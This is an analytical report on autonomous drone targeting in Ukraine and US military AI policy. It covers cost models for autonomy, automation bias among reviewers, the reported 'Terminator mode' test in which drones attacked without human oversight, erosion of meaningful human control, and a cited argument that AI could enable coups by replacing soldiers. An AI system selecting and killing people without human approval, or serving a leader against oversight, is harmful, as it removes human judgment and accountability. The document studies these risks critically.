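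One pilot can control more bombers if each needs less of the pilot's time. If the pilot gave each bomber one minute instead of four, the maximum would rise from 13.5 bombers to 51, and at 30 seconds it would be 101. An army could save that time by having software position the bomber over the target, so that the pilot only has to look and decide. It could also leave the pilot's work unchanged and allow less time to look. The formula gives the same result in both cases, but the second makes the pilot more likely to approve a target without checking it.

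Ukraine is now using much the same method for supplies. *Multi-drone control* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026), published on 6 November, describes a system in which the operator marks an area on a map and software plans routes that keep the drones apart. The drones take off one after another and fly without satellite positioning. The operator switches between them with a click and flies by hand only in the last few minutes.

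The ministry says that the Da Vinci Wolves, an assault battalion, doubled its deliveries within a month with this method. It does not say how many drones each operator had, or whether the battalion also received more drones or people, so the doubling is weak evidence of how many drones one operator can control. Supply is also a safer use to start with than attack, because an operator who hurries might drop water in the wrong field and leave soldiers thirsty for longer, but would not bomb a civilian.

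### What a person-hour must be worth

Andrii Chulyk, whose company sells drone autonomy, estimates that a drone that finds and chooses its own target would cost $2,000 to $3,000. That is $1,300 to $2,300 more than a $700 night FPV drone whose pilot chooses the target.

Suppose that the autonomous drone saves two person-hours per sortie, which is what an army would gain by freeing a crew of three for 40 minutes. Suppose also that both drones hit equally often. Autonomy then pays if

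value of a person-hour > extra price / person-hours saved

which works out at $650 with the lower price and $1,150 with the higher one. Two hours is a generous assumption, because somebody still has to arm and launch the drone. If the software saves only half an hour of a pilot's time, the person-hour has to be worth $2,600 to $4,600.

No army pays its soldiers anything like this, so if wages were the only consideration, the army should keep the pilot. In 2025 a Ukrainian soldier on the front line could earn about 120,000 hryvnias (roughly $2,800) a month including combat bonuses, or about $12 an hour over 240 hours of duty. The infantry contracts introduced in June 2026 pay more, but even three times the 2025 rate would be only $36 an hour. The most expensive soldier in the earlier sentry-post example, at $300,000 a year, costs about $150 an hour over a normal working year.

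An hour of dangerous duty costs more than the wage. Ukraine pays 15 million hryvnias, about $350,000, to the family of a soldier killed in the war. If a government counts only this payment, the risk of death closes the gap between $12 and $650 only when a crew member has about a one in 550 chance of dying in each hour of duty. At that rate, roughly 44 percent of crew members would die every month. Governments usually value lives more highly in other decisions. American transport officials, for example, value a life at over $13 million when they decide whether a safety measure is worth its cost. At that value, autonomy is worth its cost once about 1 percent of crew members die each month, which is plausible for crews that the enemy is hunting.

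However, this calculation counts all of the danger in the hours saved as a benefit of autonomy, even though an army could remove much of that danger by moving its pilots to the rear. Protecting pilots is therefore a weaker reason to let the drone choose its target than the calculation implies.

### When no more people are available

The wage matters even less to a unit that cannot get more people at any price. Imagine a unit with 60 person-hours for a night's work and $42,000 to spend on drones. A piloted sortie takes three person-hours and a $700 drone. An autonomous one takes one person-hour and a $2,500 drone. (All these numbers are assumptions, apart from the drone prices, which follow Chulyk's.)

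| Choice | Piloted sorties | Autonomous sorties | Total | Person-hours | Cost of drones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piloted only | 20 | 0 | 20 | 60 | $14,000 |
| Autonomous only | 0 | 16 | 16 | 16 | $40,000 |
| A mixture | 16 | 12 | 28 | 60 | $41,200 |

If the unit uses only piloted drones, it runs out of people with $28,000 left, and if it uses only autonomous drones, it runs out of money with 44 person-hours left. It flies the most sorties with a mixture, which adds eight to the piloted-only total for $27,200, or $3,400 each. The extra sorties are well worth the money if they are likely to stop an assault or destroy artillery, but not if there is nothing worth attacking. The value of a person-hour therefore depends on how many good targets the unit has to leave alone for lack of people.

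This is the best economic case for letting drones choose targets, and it comes directly from a manpower shortage. But the unit could also spend its spare $28,000 on making each piloted sortie more effective, which may be much cheaper.

Navigation equipment is a better investment on reusable drones because it survives the flight. If $2,000 worth of equipment on a heavy bomber lasts for 50 flights, it costs $40 a flight. In the Lasar's Group example, automating both legs saves 50 minutes of pilot time per bomber, so the equipment costs $48 for each pilot-hour saved. On an FPV drone, the same equipment would be destroyed on its first successful flight. This helps explain why a unit might automate a bomber's journey long before it can afford to do without an FPV pilot. CSIS also reports that drones that can fly automatically from take-off to landing reduce the need for replacements.

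### If one drone replaces ten

If one automated FPV can replace "up to ten" simpler drones on hard missions, as Sine Engineering claims, the result would change. Ten $700 drones cost $7,000 and one autonomous drone costs at most $3,000, so replacing ten would save the army at least $4,000 before counting labour. It would also save 29 person-hours, because ten piloted sorties take three person-hours each and one autonomous sortie takes one.

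"Up to ten" is a manufacturer's best case, but an autonomous drone can break even by replacing fewer than ten others. On equipment costs alone, the $2,000 drone breaks even if it replaces about three of the $700 drones, and the $3,000 drone if it replaces a little over four. Against a basic $400 FPV, the break-even numbers are five and seven and a half.

The army therefore needs to know why the automated drone hits more often. If it does so because it can navigate through jamming and steer its own final dive, the army can buy those functions without letting the drone choose the target. The extra hits would justify autonomous target selection only if software were also better than a pilot at finding targets, or if the pilot could not communicate with the drone when the target had to be chosen.

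### Saving labour with terminal guidance

CSIS puts hit rates at 10 to 20 percent without autonomous navigation and 70 to 80 percent with it, which suggests that most of the gain comes from steering. A crew then needs one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine, and a person still decides whether to attack. The Decoder attributes the improvement mainly to terminal guidance and says a module from The Fourth Law costs $50 to $100, well below Steckler's figure of $300.

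The table below uses the midpoint of each CSIS range. It assumes that a piloted sortie takes three person-hours and an autonomous sortie takes one, and that the autonomous drone has the same hit rate as the drone with terminal guidance.

| Drone | Price | Hit rate | Drones per hit | Equipment cost per hit | Person-hours per hit | Who picks the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flown by hand | $400 | 15% | 6.7 | $2,667 | 20 | Pilot |
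| With terminal guidance | $700 | 75% | 1.3 | $933 | 4 | Pilot |
| Autonomous | $2,500 | 75% (assumed) | 1.3 | $3,333 | 1.3 | Software |

Terminal guidance saves 16 person-hours and about $1,700 per hit. Full autonomy saves another 2.7 person-hours but costs $2,400 more, or about $900 for each extra hour saved. So an army short of people can get almost all of the labour saving while a pilot still picks every target. The other CSIS measure, drones per target, gives a similar saving. Reducing sorties from eight or nine to one or two cuts the labour from 24–27 person-hours to 3–6.

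The CSIS hit rates may be too high, because they are based partly on interviews with manufacturers. If automatic tracking makes a drone only two to four times as effective, as The Fourth Law claims, the hit rate would rise from 15 percent to between 30 and 60 percent. A hit would then take five to ten person-hours, which is still at most half of what it takes with a hand-flown drone. Terminal guidance raises the price of a drone from $400 to $700, so it lowers the equipment cost per hit if it increases the number of hits by more than 75 percent.

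The autonomous row is probably too favourable, because it assumes that software picks targets as well as a pilot does. If one in five of its hits were on decoys or wrecked vehicles, the equipment cost of each useful hit would rise from $3,333 to about $4,170. Hits on civilians or on the army's own soldiers would be far more serious, and the price of a drone does not include that harm.

### The price of the choice itself

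If a pilot takes one minute to look at the target and decide whether to attack, that minute costs about 20 cents at a Ukrainian soldier's pay. Even if a person-hour were worth $1,150, the minute would cost only about $19. Spending $1,300 more on a drone just to avoid that minute therefore costs far more than it saves.

Keeping the person in the decision has other costs, though, because the drone needs a working link when it finds a target. If jamming cuts the link to one drone in five before the pilot can choose, and all of those drones are lost, the crew has to launch 1.25 drones for each decision. With a $700 drone and three person-hours per sortie, this adds $175 and 45 minutes of labour per decision. If jamming cuts off four drones in five, the crew needs five launches per decision, which adds $2,800 and 12 person-hours. The autonomous drone is then cheaper even if labour is free.

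When one pilot controls several drones, targets may also escape while the pilot is busy. A truck parked for an hour will still be there if the pilot is busy for ten minutes, but an assault group crossing a field may not be. For moving targets, the army has to keep spare pilots waiting or accept that some targets will escape. Delay therefore does the most harm in a large attack, when many drones find targets at once and an army short of people has no spare pilots.

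## How does human control weaken while a person is still formally in charge?

An army can require a person to approve every attack, yet that person's review may rarely change the outcome. The army can give reviewers more targets than they have time to examine, or assign people who know too little to disagree with the software. It can ask them to approve an area instead of a specific vehicle, let drones continue on their own when the radio link fails, or extend an exception meant for air defence to other uses. A shortage of people gives armies a reason to do any of these things, but how often they have done so is much less certain.

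### Twelve thousand objects a week

People have to check the objects that Ukraine's Avengers software picks out, up to 12,000 a week. The time they have for each is

seconds per object = reviewers × weekly hours each × 3,600 / objects per week

Suppose that ten reviewers each spend 40 hours a week on nothing else. They have two minutes per object, and less if the unit is short of people:

| Reviewers | Hours each per week | Time per object |
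|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 | 4 minutes |
| 10 | 40 | 2 minutes |
| 5 | 40 | 1 minute |
| 5, with other duties | 20 | 30 seconds |

These are averages, and some days bring many more objects than others. If a third of the week's objects appeared on the day of a Russian assault, ten reviewers working eight hours would have 72 seconds for each. A reviewer could easily confirm in that time that an object on an open road is a tank, but finding out whether a van outside a farmhouse belongs to a drone crew or to the farmer may take hours of watching.

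Most of the 12,000 objects probably never become targets, because the software may report the same truck several times and Ukraine cannot attack everything it sees. If the reviewers considered only one object in ten, they would have 20 minutes for each. But if software ranks the objects to select that tenth, nobody reviews the rest.

The Cipher Brief reports that Ukrainian officials say Avengers is meant to filter information for people, not replace their judgement, but it warns that exhausted analysts may "rubber-stamp" the system's suggestions. This risk is plausible, but the article gives no approval rates or review times from Ukraine to show that it has occurred.

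The American Maven Smart System is a better-documented example of software shrinking a targeting staff. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, 20 people using Maven matched a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the Iraq war, so each person handles about a hundred times as much. Much of the old cell's work was probably collecting and passing on information, which software can do without affecting the decision, and the 20 could use the time they save to examine each target more carefully. But in the recent war against Iran, American commanders reportedly used Maven to attack thousands of targets in a short period, so at least some of the time saved was used to attack more quickly.

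The best-known allegation that officers approved targets by reflex comes from Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, citing six unnamed intelligence officers, reported that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target, and the officers said the main check was whether the person was a man. They also said the army knew the system was wrong in about 10 percent of cases.

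The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants or predict who is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it could attack, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues partly agree with the army. They write that early reports of decisions made in seconds were probably incorrect, and that the army's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders were willing to accept. Outsiders can't resolve the dispute without records of the reviews.

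Even if the officer's account is right, a lack of people doesn't explain the short checks well. At 20 seconds each, one reviewer could check 37,000 names in about 206 hours. At half an hour each, the names would take 18,500 hours, or 23 eight-hour days for a hundred reviewers. Few of the 300,000 reservists Israel had called up could do intelligence work, but Israel could surely have found a hundred who could. If the checks were that short, it was because commanders wanted targets quickly and accepted the errors.

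### Why reviewers agree with the software

Having enough time does not help if reviewers accept whatever the software suggests, a tendency called automation bias. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on it in a military setting. The researchers asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge by the shape of the wings and tail, which were partly hidden. An AI or a human analyst then suggested an answer, which was randomly right or wrong, and participants could change theirs.

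People changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. Random advice on a yes-or-no question agrees with a person about half the time, so they probably switched in nearly half of the rounds where the advice disagreed with them. They switched more often when the picture was harder, and less often if they had done well during practice.

People's knowledge of AI also affected how much they followed the AI. Those with the least knowledge and experience changed their answers about 20 percent of the time. The figure rose to 25 percent for people with somewhat more, and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. When the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested, however, people deferred most to the human analyst.

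This matters for an army short of operators because software lets it use less skilled ones, who, according to CSIS, may be trained for a day or less. A day's training might teach a soldier enough to trust the software but not enough to recognise when it is wrong. That is an extrapolation from a survey of civilians, in which the differences were only a few percentage points.

Longer training may help. Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public aged 25 or under who had been to university, on the same task. The cadets changed their answers 14 percent of the time, and the public 23 percent. The cadets were almost twice as likely to follow a well-tested adviser as a poorly tested one, while the public hardly distinguished between the two. In the easier rounds, where anyone could check the AI's advice against the picture, the public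 followed wrong advice in 9 percent of trials.

Kahn and colleagues cautiously credit the cadets' military education. A simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at recognising aircraft, since people who know the answer have less reason to change it. During practice, the cadets got 77 percent right, while the public got 52 percent, about the same as guessing. Neither group had to do the task at the end of a night shift with a queue of targets waiting.

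More accurate software can make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more errors of this kind when automation is consistently highly accurate than when its accuracy varies. Suppose software mislabels 5 percent of 12,000 objects and reviewers catch half of the mistakes, so 300 get through. Better software mislabels 1 percent, but the reviewers relax and catch only a fifth of the mistakes, so 96 get through. The results improve even though the reviewers contribute less. An army that badly needs those reviewers elsewhere might reasonably question whether to keep them on this task.

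One reason to keep human reviewers is that the enemy can suddenly make the software less accurate. CSIS notes that recognition models need constant updates because armies keep changing their decoys and camouflage. If a new camouflage pattern raised the error rate from 1 to 20 percent, reviewers who still caught only a fifth of the errors would miss 1,920.

Accidents have happened both when crews trusted a machine and when they overruled one. During the Iraq war in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. Horowitz and Kahn blame both faulty automatic identification and an established habit of relying on the automatic settings. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under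 extreme stress, rejected that identification.

### A number for the person's contribution

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a way to measure how much of an outcome is due to the person. In their model of a weapon, software labels each object as a target or not, and an operator then decides whether to attack it. The operator's share of responsibility is

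responsibility = H(X | Y) / H(X)

X is the operator's decision, Y is the software's label, and H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability. H(X) is how unpredictable the operator's decisions are when the labels are unknown, and H(X | Y) is how unpredictable they remain when the labels are known. The operator's share is zero if the labels are enough to predict every decision, and 100 percent if they don't help at all.

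Suppose that the software labels half of all objects as targets, and that the operator goes along with either label 90 percent of the time. Attacks and refusals are then equally common, so H(X) is 1 bit. H(X | Y) is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits, which gives the operator a share of 47 percent. The share falls steeply as agreement approaches 100 percent:

| How often the operator follows the label | Operator's share |
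|---|---|
| 50% | 100% |
| 80% | 72% |
| 90% | 47% |
| 99% | 8% |
| 100% | 0% |

An article in Small Wars Journal argues that operators must have the authority to dismiss any recommendation, even one with high statistical confidence. The operator in the 99 percent row has that authority but still contributes only 8 percent. Douer and Meyer conclude that people often contribute little even when they perform major parts of the task, so broad policies of keeping a human in the loop are misleading. The operator may still take the blame if something goes wrong, serving as what Douer and Meyer call a "moral crumple zone".

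However, the measure reflects how independent operators are, whether or not they are right. An operator who tossed a coin for every target would score 100 percent, while one who studied each picture carefully and agreed with excellent software would score close to zero, even though that operator might well have stopped an attack on a bus if the software had proposed one. A low score is therefore a reason to look more closely at a review process, but it does not prove that the review is worthless.

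The model also leaves out time, which a short-handed unit lacks most. It scores an operator who must approve each attack the same as one who can only veto it, because both have the final word. But if the operator has two seconds to react and doesn't decide in time, the attack goes ahead only under the veto arrangement. And the model assumes that the operator has information the software doesn't, such as a view through a different sensor. An operator who sees only a cropped image selected by the software has little basis for disagreeing with its label, so accepting the label may be sensible.

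Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, goes further than Douer and Meyer. In UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, he calls the human in the loop "a nonsensical argument" because operators are almost always under pressure to defer to the machine's speed and authority. The aircraft experiments don't support a claim this broad, since even untrained members of the public seem to have kept their own answer in about half of the disagreements.

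### Approving an area instead of a target

A supervisor with ten drones can save time by approving an area and letting the drones find the targets in it. If each target takes a minute to check, approving ten takes ten minutes. Approving one area might take a minute or two regardless of the number of drones, so this method particularly suits an army with few operators.

When a supervisor approves an area for drones to search, the approval rests on what the supervisor knew before the drones arrived. A car at 40 kilometres an hour covers almost seven kilometres in ten minutes, so it could be well outside the area at the time of the approval and inside it when the drones begin to search. The same problem arises when a supervisor approves a group, such as a column of trucks, and an ambulance later joins it.

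A person who approves an attack has less control the larger the approved area and the longer the approval lasts. Giving five minutes' approval to attack a trench that scouts have watched all morning is very close to approving a specific target. If the approval covers ten square kilometres of villages for an hour, the person leaves nearly every decision to the software.

The Cairo Review's *Governing AI Under Fire in Ukraine* describes an interface that lets one operator manage several ground robots at once. The interface's Ukrainian developers insist that people keep control of lethal targeting, but according to the article, battlefield pressure is testing this principle.

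### The "Terminator mode" test

The most extreme known example of approving an area became public on 10 June 2026 in the magazine New Scientist. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, told the magazine about a test near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar some two years earlier. Ten quadcopters flew three to five kilometres toward the front for about ten minutes, then switched to what he called "Terminator mode", in which software on each drone searched the area and attacked what it found.

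Nobody could watch or intervene, because the drones had no video link or other connection. "Everything it sees will be killed," Kokhanovskyy said. SOFX's *Ukraine’s AI-Powered ‘Terminator’ Drones Made First Killings Without Human Control* (2026) recounts that pilots later flew other drones over the area and found "a couple of soldiers, one truck". No camera had recorded the strikes, so the investigators inferred that the ten drones were responsible. That inference could be wrong, because the front line was full of artillery and other drones.

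Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) says a manufacturer has "confirmed" the killings, but that word is too strong for one businessman's account. No published version of that account says Kokhanovskyy was at the launch. The defence ministry did not comment, and in August UNITED24 Media wrote that his statements were still the only evidence. The date is also unclear. SOFX says the test took place during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, which fits the summer of 2023 better than mid-2024, when Russia was attacking at Chasiv Yar.

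Better evidence about fully autonomous attacks may never appear. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) points out that drones without a data link may leave no video or operator logs, which makes it hard to check whether an attack was lawful or who was responsible.

Several outlets called these the first such killings. But in 2021, a United Nations panel reported that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones in Libya could attack without a data connection to an operator. The panel did not establish that they had killed anyone in that mode.

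Kokhanovskyy said that Ukraine never used the method more widely. One academic who commented on the report concluded that the test must have shown the military value of keeping people in the loop, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). That is possible, but unreliable software, high prices or the risk to Ukraine's own troops would explain equally well why Ukraine didn't expand the method. The test can't have saved much labour, since people still had to launch ten drones and then send pilots to find out what the drones had hit.

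The test is consistent with CSIS's finding, from interviews in roughly the same period, that decisions to attack remained "squarely in the human domain", because one trial of ten drones would not change the general pattern. CSIS also reported that the Ukrainian military's long-term goal is to automate everything that works better automated and involve people only in the decision to attack.

Ukrainians have since differed on what should happen to that decision. Danylo Tsvok, the head of the defence ministry's AI centre, said in spring 2026 that the aim was "not about reaching 100% autonomy" but about being efficient (Gatopoulos and Arhirova, *Ukraine bets on battlefield AI as the race for weapons autonomy intensifies*). A drone developer for the National Guard, who goes by "Walrus", told Euromaidan Press that both sides already had the capability but did not use it widely. He expected this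 to change within 18 months.

Ukraine's rules still require a person to verify the target in the final stage. Tom's Hardware reports that Kokhanovskyy would "love to operate without that restriction", and that other officials at the event where he spoke said the government was discussing with companies how to loosen it.

### When the link fails

A crew has to decide before launch what the drone should do if it loses contact. It can turn back, land, crash, continue to a target the pilot has already chosen, or look for a target by itself. As long as the link works, this choice has no effect, and an observer would see a person approving every attack.

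Enemy jamming can determine how often a person approves an attack, even when the orders stay the same. Suppose a brigade's drones need a pilot's approval to attack while they are connected, but may attack without it if they lose the link. If jamming cuts off one drone in five before the pilot can decide, a pilot still approves most of the attacks. If it cuts off four in five, most attacks happen without approval.

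Short-handed units have the strongest reason to choose a setting that lets a jammed drone attack, because each drone lost to jamming wastes its crew's work. A commander with plenty of crews can tolerate those losses for longer.

The documented cases are more limited. Gatopoulos and Arhirova report that many newer Ukrainian systems become more autonomous when jammed so that they stay on their target. But a software update might be enough to make such a drone look for another target when it loses its first.

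Small Wars Journal describes such changes as a particular danger for American forces, whose rules are written for weapons that stay much the same after the military buys them. Commanders could come to see removing the person as a practical necessity, and the practice could become normal before anyone more senior had approved it. This is a prediction, but it fits how Ukrainian brigades already adapt their drones, often within weeks and without waiting for the ministry.

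### Exceptions for defence

Even strict policies usually make an exception for weapons, such as naval guns and some interceptors, that defend against fast or massed attacks. The Cipher Brief notes that American policy allows a supervised weapon to choose its own targets when it is protecting a base or ship and there is little time to react. The exception is easy to justify when the targets are missiles and drones with nobody aboard.

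The exception for defence against saturation attacks could spread because its terms are loose. An attack saturates a defence when it brings more targets than the crews can handle, so the threshold depends on the number of crews. If each crew can deal with three drones at once, the 31st drone saturates ten crews and the 16th saturates five. A unit at half strength can therefore claim the exception in attacks that a full unit would handle by hand. "Defence" is just as loose a term, since a robot that guards a trench with a machine gun is defending a fixed position even though its targets are people.

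The technology can also move between weapons. CSIS reports that Ukrainian companies sell autonomy as separate modules, which fit small attack drones, long-range drones and gun turrets on ground robots. Kokhanovskyy is now building a battery of 64 interceptors that needs people only at the last step, according to Small Wars Journal. But a company would have to retrain software that recognises a drone against the sky before it could recognise a soldier in a wood.

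There is little evidence so far that defensive exceptions spread in this way. Navies have used automatic guns for decades, and this has not led armies to adopt guns that select people as targets. Today's weapons, however, are cheap and numerous, and the units using them can modify them.

### Soldiers who can refuse

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) lists "gradual disempowerment" among the dangers that arms control should address. The term means that people gradually lose influence over institutions as AI takes over the work those institutions needed them for. Soldiers, for example, have influence over a government because it needs them to obey.

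The influence of the people who carry out orders has sometimes been decisive. In August 1991 officers of the KGB's Alpha unit balked at storming the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within three days. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that a leader who could replace soldiers with loyal AI systems would no longer need their cooperation.

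When soldiers refuse to fight, their army may also start to treat them better. After French troops refused to attack in 1917, Pétain stopped the deadly offensives and gave them more leave. Ukraine introduced fixed-term contracts for its infantry when some 200,000 soldiers were absent without leave. A manpower shortage caused by desertion gives soldiers some bargaining power, but autonomous weapons could take it away, because an army that can fill posts with machines has less reason to make such concessions.

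One reply is that soldiers often obey terrible orders. In Beijing in 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Tiananmen Square. The army imprisoned him and sent in other officers' troops, who killed hundreds of people or more. Soldiers also commit crimes that nobody ordered because they are afraid or want revenge, and a machine would not act from those motives. Engineers could build weapons that reject certain targets, although whoever controls the software could remove that limit.

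Autonomous weapons still need people to arm, repair and program them, and these people, like soldiers, can refuse. But there are fewer of them than the soldiers the weapons replace, and a technician who changes a drone's battery may not know what it will attack.

### Casualties that restrain leaders

Immanuel Kant argued in 1795 that citizens who have a say in whether to go to war will hesitate, because they will have to fight it and pay for it. If machines do more of the fighting, leaders lose one reason to avoid or end a war. Days after 18 American soldiers died in a battle in Mogadishu in October 1993, President Bill Clinton announced that American troops would leave Somalia. In 2011 the Obama administration told Congress that the bombing of Libya did not require its approval under the War Powers Resolution, partly because few Americans were in danger.

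The Libyan case involved crewed jets as well as drones, so it shows the effect of low risk, not autonomy. Heavy losses do not always restrain leaders either. Russia continued its war through a year in which, by Ukraine's count, more than 400,000 Russian soldiers were killed or wounded. The argument hardly applies to Ukraine, which did not choose the war and could end its casualties immediately only by surrendering.

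Remote control already removes much of the restraint that casualties impose, because operators can work far from the front. They can still refuse an order just as riflemen can, and an army loses that check only when it no longer needs operators.

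## What do law and policy require, and does a shortage of people excuse less control?

No treaty requires a person to approve each strike. The laws of war require the people who plan and order attacks to check their targets, but only as far as "feasible", and an army with few operators might argue that it can feasibly check less. The United States and Ukraine have added their own rules, and in November 2026 states spent a week in Geneva arguing over whether to negotiate a treaty.

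### What attackers must do

Most of the relevant law is in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions. Russia and Ukraine have joined it. The United States has not, but its military manual sets out similar duties. Attackers must distinguish military targets from civilians and civilian property. They may not attack if they expect the harm to civilians to be excessive compared with the military advantage. They must also take precautions, which means doing "everything feasible" to verify the target, choosing weapons and methods that keep civilian harm low, and calling off the attack if the target turns out not to be military.

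Suppose a drone crew sees a van outside a farmhouse. The crew may attack only if the van is a military target, for example because enemy soldiers are using it. If a family lives in the house, the crew has to weigh the likely harm to them against the military value of destroying the van. Precautions might include watching for another 15 minutes, using a smaller warhead or waiting until the van drives away.

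Few civilians remain on much of the Ukrainian front, but the law also protects soldiers who are wounded or have surrendered. When three Russians surrendered to a ground robot near Lyman, its operators could see what they were doing. A weapon that recognised and attacked soldiers on its own would need software that can tell whether a soldier is raising his hands or a rifle.

These duties bind people, not machines. Gerald Mako concludes in Small Wars Journal that the law requires human judgment to apply them. But people can exercise some of that judgment before launch. A commander who sends out a Harpy, for example, can first consider whether civilians are likely to be near the enemy's radars. Protocol I does not specify how close to the strike the last human decision must be, and much of the legal dispute about autonomous weapons is over this question.

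### The American directive

American policy also does not require a person to approve each attack. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in Pentagon policy, according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published before the 2023 revision. Just Security reports that American diplomats told the UN in 2016 that the "appropriate levels" wording was deliberately vague because the right level of judgment depends on where and how a weapon operates.

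The directive is much more specific about procedure. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the military fields it. They must confirm, among other things, that lawyers have reviewed the weapon and that its design takes account of risks to people and objects that are not targets. If new software substantially changes an approved weapon's targets or missions, the weapon needs a new review. Ukrainian brigades might be able to update their drones within weeks so that the drones search for targets by themselves. An American unit that did this without first obtaining approval would break the rules.

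Weapons that choose their own targets under an operator's supervision do not need the senior review if they are defending a staffed base or a crewed vehicle or ship against a "time-critical" or "saturation" attack. The 2023 version also exempts weapons that defend unmanned vehicles, and for these the attack need not be urgent or large.

The exception applies only to "materiel" targets, meaning equipment rather than people. A robot that defended a trench by choosing soldiers to shoot would still need the full review. However, equipment can have people in it, like the two friendly aircraft that Patriot batteries shot down in 2003. Defensive weapons exempt from the review must still allow appropriate human judgment.

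The directive does not list a lack of operators among its exceptions, although a short-handed unit could more easily claim to face a saturation attack. The Pentagon can also waive the senior review for "urgent military need", and a wartime shortage might well qualify. But the waiver does not cover the requirement for human judgment. The services must certify that operators have enough training to exercise that judgment, which makes it harder to fill gaps with people who know only how to operate the controls.

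Human Rights Watch (2023) called for transparent reviews and limited use of waivers, and noted that the directive does not apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones. The directive also excludes munitions that an operator guides by hand over a wire, so it probably does not apply to piloted fibre-optic FPV drones.

### The changes of 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. CSIS dates the memorandum to 5 June, so the deadline was 3 September. No revised text seems to have become public since.

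The memorandum could lead to looser or tighter rules. It tells agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to the rapid use of AI, but it also requires military AI to be controllable, which it defines as "the ability to monitor the operation and outcomes of a system" and to correct the system as needed. A drone that searches for targets without a radio link does not easily fit that definition. According to a Council on Foreign Relations article with Nguyen and Horowitz, the memorandum also makes the military chain of command, rather than outside regulators, accountable for AI.

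The memorandum also weakens another possible restraint, the conditions that AI companies attach to their products. The Pentagon and Anthropic fell out in February 2026, partly over the use of Anthropic's AI model in fully autonomous weapons. The memorandum now requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate its policies, although it allows temporary exceptions.

Members of Congress want to turn parts of the directive into law. Senator Mark Kelly introduced *S. 4682* (2026), a bill on human judgment in autonomous weapons, on 4 June. Six days later the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the 2027 defence bill that would require "appropriate levels of human judgment", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Putting the requirement into law would matter even if the wording stayed the same,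 because the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive but only Congress could repeal a law.

The House committee's version would extend the directive to mission planning, according to *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* in Air & Space Forces Magazine. This would fill a large gap, because with software like Maven, people and machines may settle most of the target list long before anyone launches a weapon, and a rule that covers only the weapon would not affect those decisions.

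The Pentagon is also short of people to apply the rules it already has. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, reports that the Pentagon's responsible-AI office had filled three of its ten posts in February 2026. Government auditors found that 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's responsible-AI plan were unfinished in April, and that its responsible-AI council had not met between late 2024 and August 2025. Officials said the staff had been busy with other work, including guidance on generative AI. Directive 3000.09 requires the AI in weapons to follow the responsible-AI plan, so a shortage of oversight staff can weaken control even when every drone has a pilot.

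### Ukraine's rule on the final decision

Ukraine officially says it does not field weapons that can select and attack targets without a person. Small Wars Journal reports that Ukraine also prohibits AI "during the final stage of target interception", but does not name the law or order. Taken literally, the ban would outlaw terminal guidance, which Ukrainian crews use openly, and interceptors that the defence ministry advertises as steering themselves into Shaheds. Ukraine presumably means that software may not make the final decision to attack, at least when the target is a person.

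Even that version is hard to apply. For instance, it is unclear whether an operator who approves a stretch of trench has made the final decision about each soldier in it. If the "Terminator mode" test happened as described, it would contradict the official position on any reading of the ban.

The government and drone companies are reportedly discussing loosening the rule. The result could be anything from an exception for vehicles to permission to attack people, and nobody has published a proposal. Ukraine could change the rule quickly because it is Ukraine's own, but Protocol I would still apply to every attack.

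### When operators are scarce, what is feasible?

Protocol I does not define "feasible". The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and incendiary bombs, defines it in its rules on mines. Feasible precautions are those that are "practicable or practically possible", given all the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military ones. Britain and several other states have said they read Protocol I the same way.

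A short-handed army could use this definition to argue for shorter checks, because the number of operators on duty is one of the circumstances at the time. If a brigade has one operator and ten drones over a battlefield, it may not be practicable for that operator to spend five minutes on each target, and the law does not require what is impracticable. On this view, a shorter check that would be unlawful for a fully staffed brigade could be lawful for this one.

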